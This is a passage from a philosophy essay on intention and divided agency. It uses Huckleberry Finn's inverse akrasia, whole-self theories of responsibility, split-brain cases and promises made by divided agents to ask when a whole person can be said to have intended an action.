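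Later Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, but then he remembers how kind Jim has been to him. *Being true to your true self* (Oxford University Press, 2015) describes his hands trembling as he decides, "All right, then, I'll GO to hell." He then tears up the letter.

Huck does the right thing against his own mistaken judgement, which philosophers call *inverse akrasia*. Such cases are awkward for spokesperson views. If Huck wants his conscience to move him, then on Frankfurt's account his sympathy for Jim has the same standing as the unwilling addict's craving. Velleman's desire to act in accordance with reasons would presumably favour turning Jim in, since Huck thinks he has better reason to do that. On these views, then, the best thing Huck does would count as something he failed to prevent.

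Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, propose that an act reflects the agent to the degree that the motives behind it are integrated with the rest of his personality. Beliefs and desires are more integrated the deeper they are and the less they conflict with the person's other deep attitudes. On this view reason has no special position, so an appetite or a feeling can reflect the agent just as well as a considered judgement. They praise Huck because his concern for Jim shows what he is like, despite what he learned at Sunday school.

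A defender of Frankfurt could reply that Huck does take sides when he tears up the letter. That seems right, but it doesn't cover the case of the men on the river, because Huck feels low after deceiving them and thinks he has done wrong.

One difficulty for the whole-self view is how to weigh a desire's depth against its freedom from conflict. Ruth's wish to leave is deep but strongly opposed, while her wish to flick a crumb off the table is shallow and unopposed, so we can't say which act would reflect her more until we know how to weigh the two. Brunning (2015), in *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, also criticises the ideal of a mind without conflict. Arpaly and Schroeder needn't accept that ideal, because they can use integration to measure how far an act reflects someone without claiming that everyone should be more integrated.

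In *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Rudy-Hiller imagines another Huck, who overcomes his sympathy and turns Jim in. In the example, turning Jim in doesn't express anything Huck cares about, but he still seems to be to blame for it. Rudy-Hiller is mainly arguing against the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who holds that people are responsible only for actions that express what they care about. The whole-self view allows for degrees, but it seems to imply that this Huck deserves less blame than a boy who had always wanted to catch a runaway.

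Rudy-Hiller argues that someone can be in the grip of a norm without caring about it. A person might keep kosher from childhood and then suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to him. This is a good answer to the objection that a realistic Huck would care somewhat about the morality he grew up with, and it also shows why we can't use the whole-self view to determine what someone intended. Even if turning Jim in didn't reflect Huck much, he would have intended it, because he would have settled on doing it, found someone to tell, and given up his plans for the rest of the journey.

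Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel doesn't support Arpaly's use of it, especially given the final part. There Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's absurdly elaborate plan to free Jim, which leaves Jim locked up for weeks. Huck's concern may therefore have been shallower than it looked on the river. This possibility doesn't refute the whole-self view, which implies only that Huck deserves as much credit as the depth of his concern warrants.

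People may also see whatever they approve of as deep. In a study by George Newman, Joshua Knobe and Paul Bloom, discussed by Oxford University Press, people's own moral views affected whether they thought a man's feelings revealed who he really was. The same bias may affect how modern readers judge Huck, since they approve of his sympathy but not his conscience.

### What we can say instead

If it is wrong to say that someone intended a result, a weaker claim about them may still be true.

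| Case | Too strong | Still true, or at least possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shirt | The patient intended to undo it | Her hand undid it |
| The blocks | Jenkins intended to spoil the pattern | He moved the blocks intentionally and spoiled the pattern unintentionally |
| The boat | Owen planned to trade in fittings | He intended each purchase and each sale |
| The shovel | P.S. chose it to go with the chicken | His right hemisphere intended to match the snow |

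Spoiling the pattern can still be Jenkins's action even if it was unintended, just as someone who turns on a light can alert a burglar without meaning to. What a person knows also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. He poisons the people inside intentionally, although he doesn't intend to harm them. Similarly, if Ruth had known that another week's delay would cost her the flat, she might have lost it intentionally without intending to lose it.

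O'Brien holds that only agents, not their parts, perform intentional actions. On this view, P.S.'s right hemisphere literally intended to match the snow only if the hemisphere is itself an agent, as Schechter thinks it is. When Ruth says that part of her intends to leave, she probably means only that she has a strong desire to leave.

People can use talk of parts to excuse themselves. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) argues that someone whose beliefs and desires vary with context can rationally attribute attitudes to "part of me" as well as to "me". She can even judge what is best from the part's standpoint and act on that judgement instead of her more comprehensive one. But the paper counts this as *akrasia*, so she has still acted against her own better judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alfred Mele similarly argues against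 Velleman that someone who acts on a motive he disowns may still be taking part in the action, though badly.

### Evidence that the whole person intended it

Metapsychology's review of Arpaly's later book, *Unprincipled Virtue*, raises the objection that Huck might say he doesn't want or intend to be nice to Jim and just can't help it. His actions on the river are good evidence against this. When the men decide to look at the raft, he finds a new way to keep them off it, and he later tears up the letter, accepting that he will go to hell forever, as he believes. Someone acting on reflex doesn't adjust his means to new information, and someone giving way to an impulse doesn't usually consider the consequences first.

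Bratman's man with the video games watches each target separately and stops once he sees that he has hit one. This suggests another sign that someone is aiming at a result, which is that they stop trying once they see they have achieved it. If Ruth's sister were right that Ruth was aiming to lose the flat, we should expect Ruth to stop making excuses as soon as the other couple had signed.

When a mind may be divided, these signs show that something had an intention, but not that the whole person did. The alter who took the baby in Denny-Shaffer's case planned it carefully, but one part of her mind could have done all the planning. To attribute the intention to the whole woman, we would want evidence that information available to the host could have changed the plan, and that the host had accepted what she would lose by carrying it out.

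Suppose a split-brain patient plays Bratman's two games, one with each hand, and looks just like the ambidextrous man. Then his left hemisphere alone receives a message that target 2 no longer pays anything. A player with an intact brain would abandon the second game. If the patient's left hand, which his right hemisphere mostly controls, keeps aiming at target 2, this is evidence that each hemisphere had its own plan and that he never had a single plan to try for both targets.

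The experimenter would have to keep the patient from speaking, because his right hemisphere might hear him mutter that the second game was pointless. If that hemisphere then stopped, this would show cooperation, but not that the two hemispheres shared a plan from the start.

### Relying on a divided person

If Ruth intends to move and the van breaks down, we can expect her to find another van. When only a part of someone intends something, we also have to know whether that part will be in control before we can make this kind of prediction. For example, knowing whether this is a buying month helps us guess what Owen will do with a box of brass hinges more than knowing how much he has spent on the boat.

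False attributions also lead to bad predictions. If Ruth's sister believes Ruth lost the flat on purpose, she won't bother to tell her about another one, though Ruth might take it at once.

*Moral Worth* (Arpaly 2002) asks why the same action earns some people much more praise or blame than others. Their intentions are surely part of the answer, but people can also be to blame for things they didn't intend. Owen's brother has lent him money for the boat three times. His brother can't fairly accuse him of borrowing under false pretences, since Owen meant to finish the boat each time. But after the second sale Owen knew he might sell again, and he could have guarded against that by giving his brother the key to the garage. A patient with an anarchic hand isn't to blame when it grabs something, but she might be if she carries hot soup past a child knowing that the hand does this.

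A promise normally gives the other person a claim on you and a reason to expect that you will do what you said. A divided agent's promise can give the claim without giving as much reason for the expectation. Owen's promise to finish the boat gives his brother a claim that lasts through the selling months, because it was Owen who promised, but his brother has much less reason to expect a boat, because so far Owen's building plans have never prevented a sale.

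Owen's sincerity doesn't help much here, because he is sincere every spring. It would help to have an arrangement that still works when his aims change, such as leaving the fittings at his brother's house. His brother could also wait until autumn and ask Owen to make the same promise again before lending him any more money.
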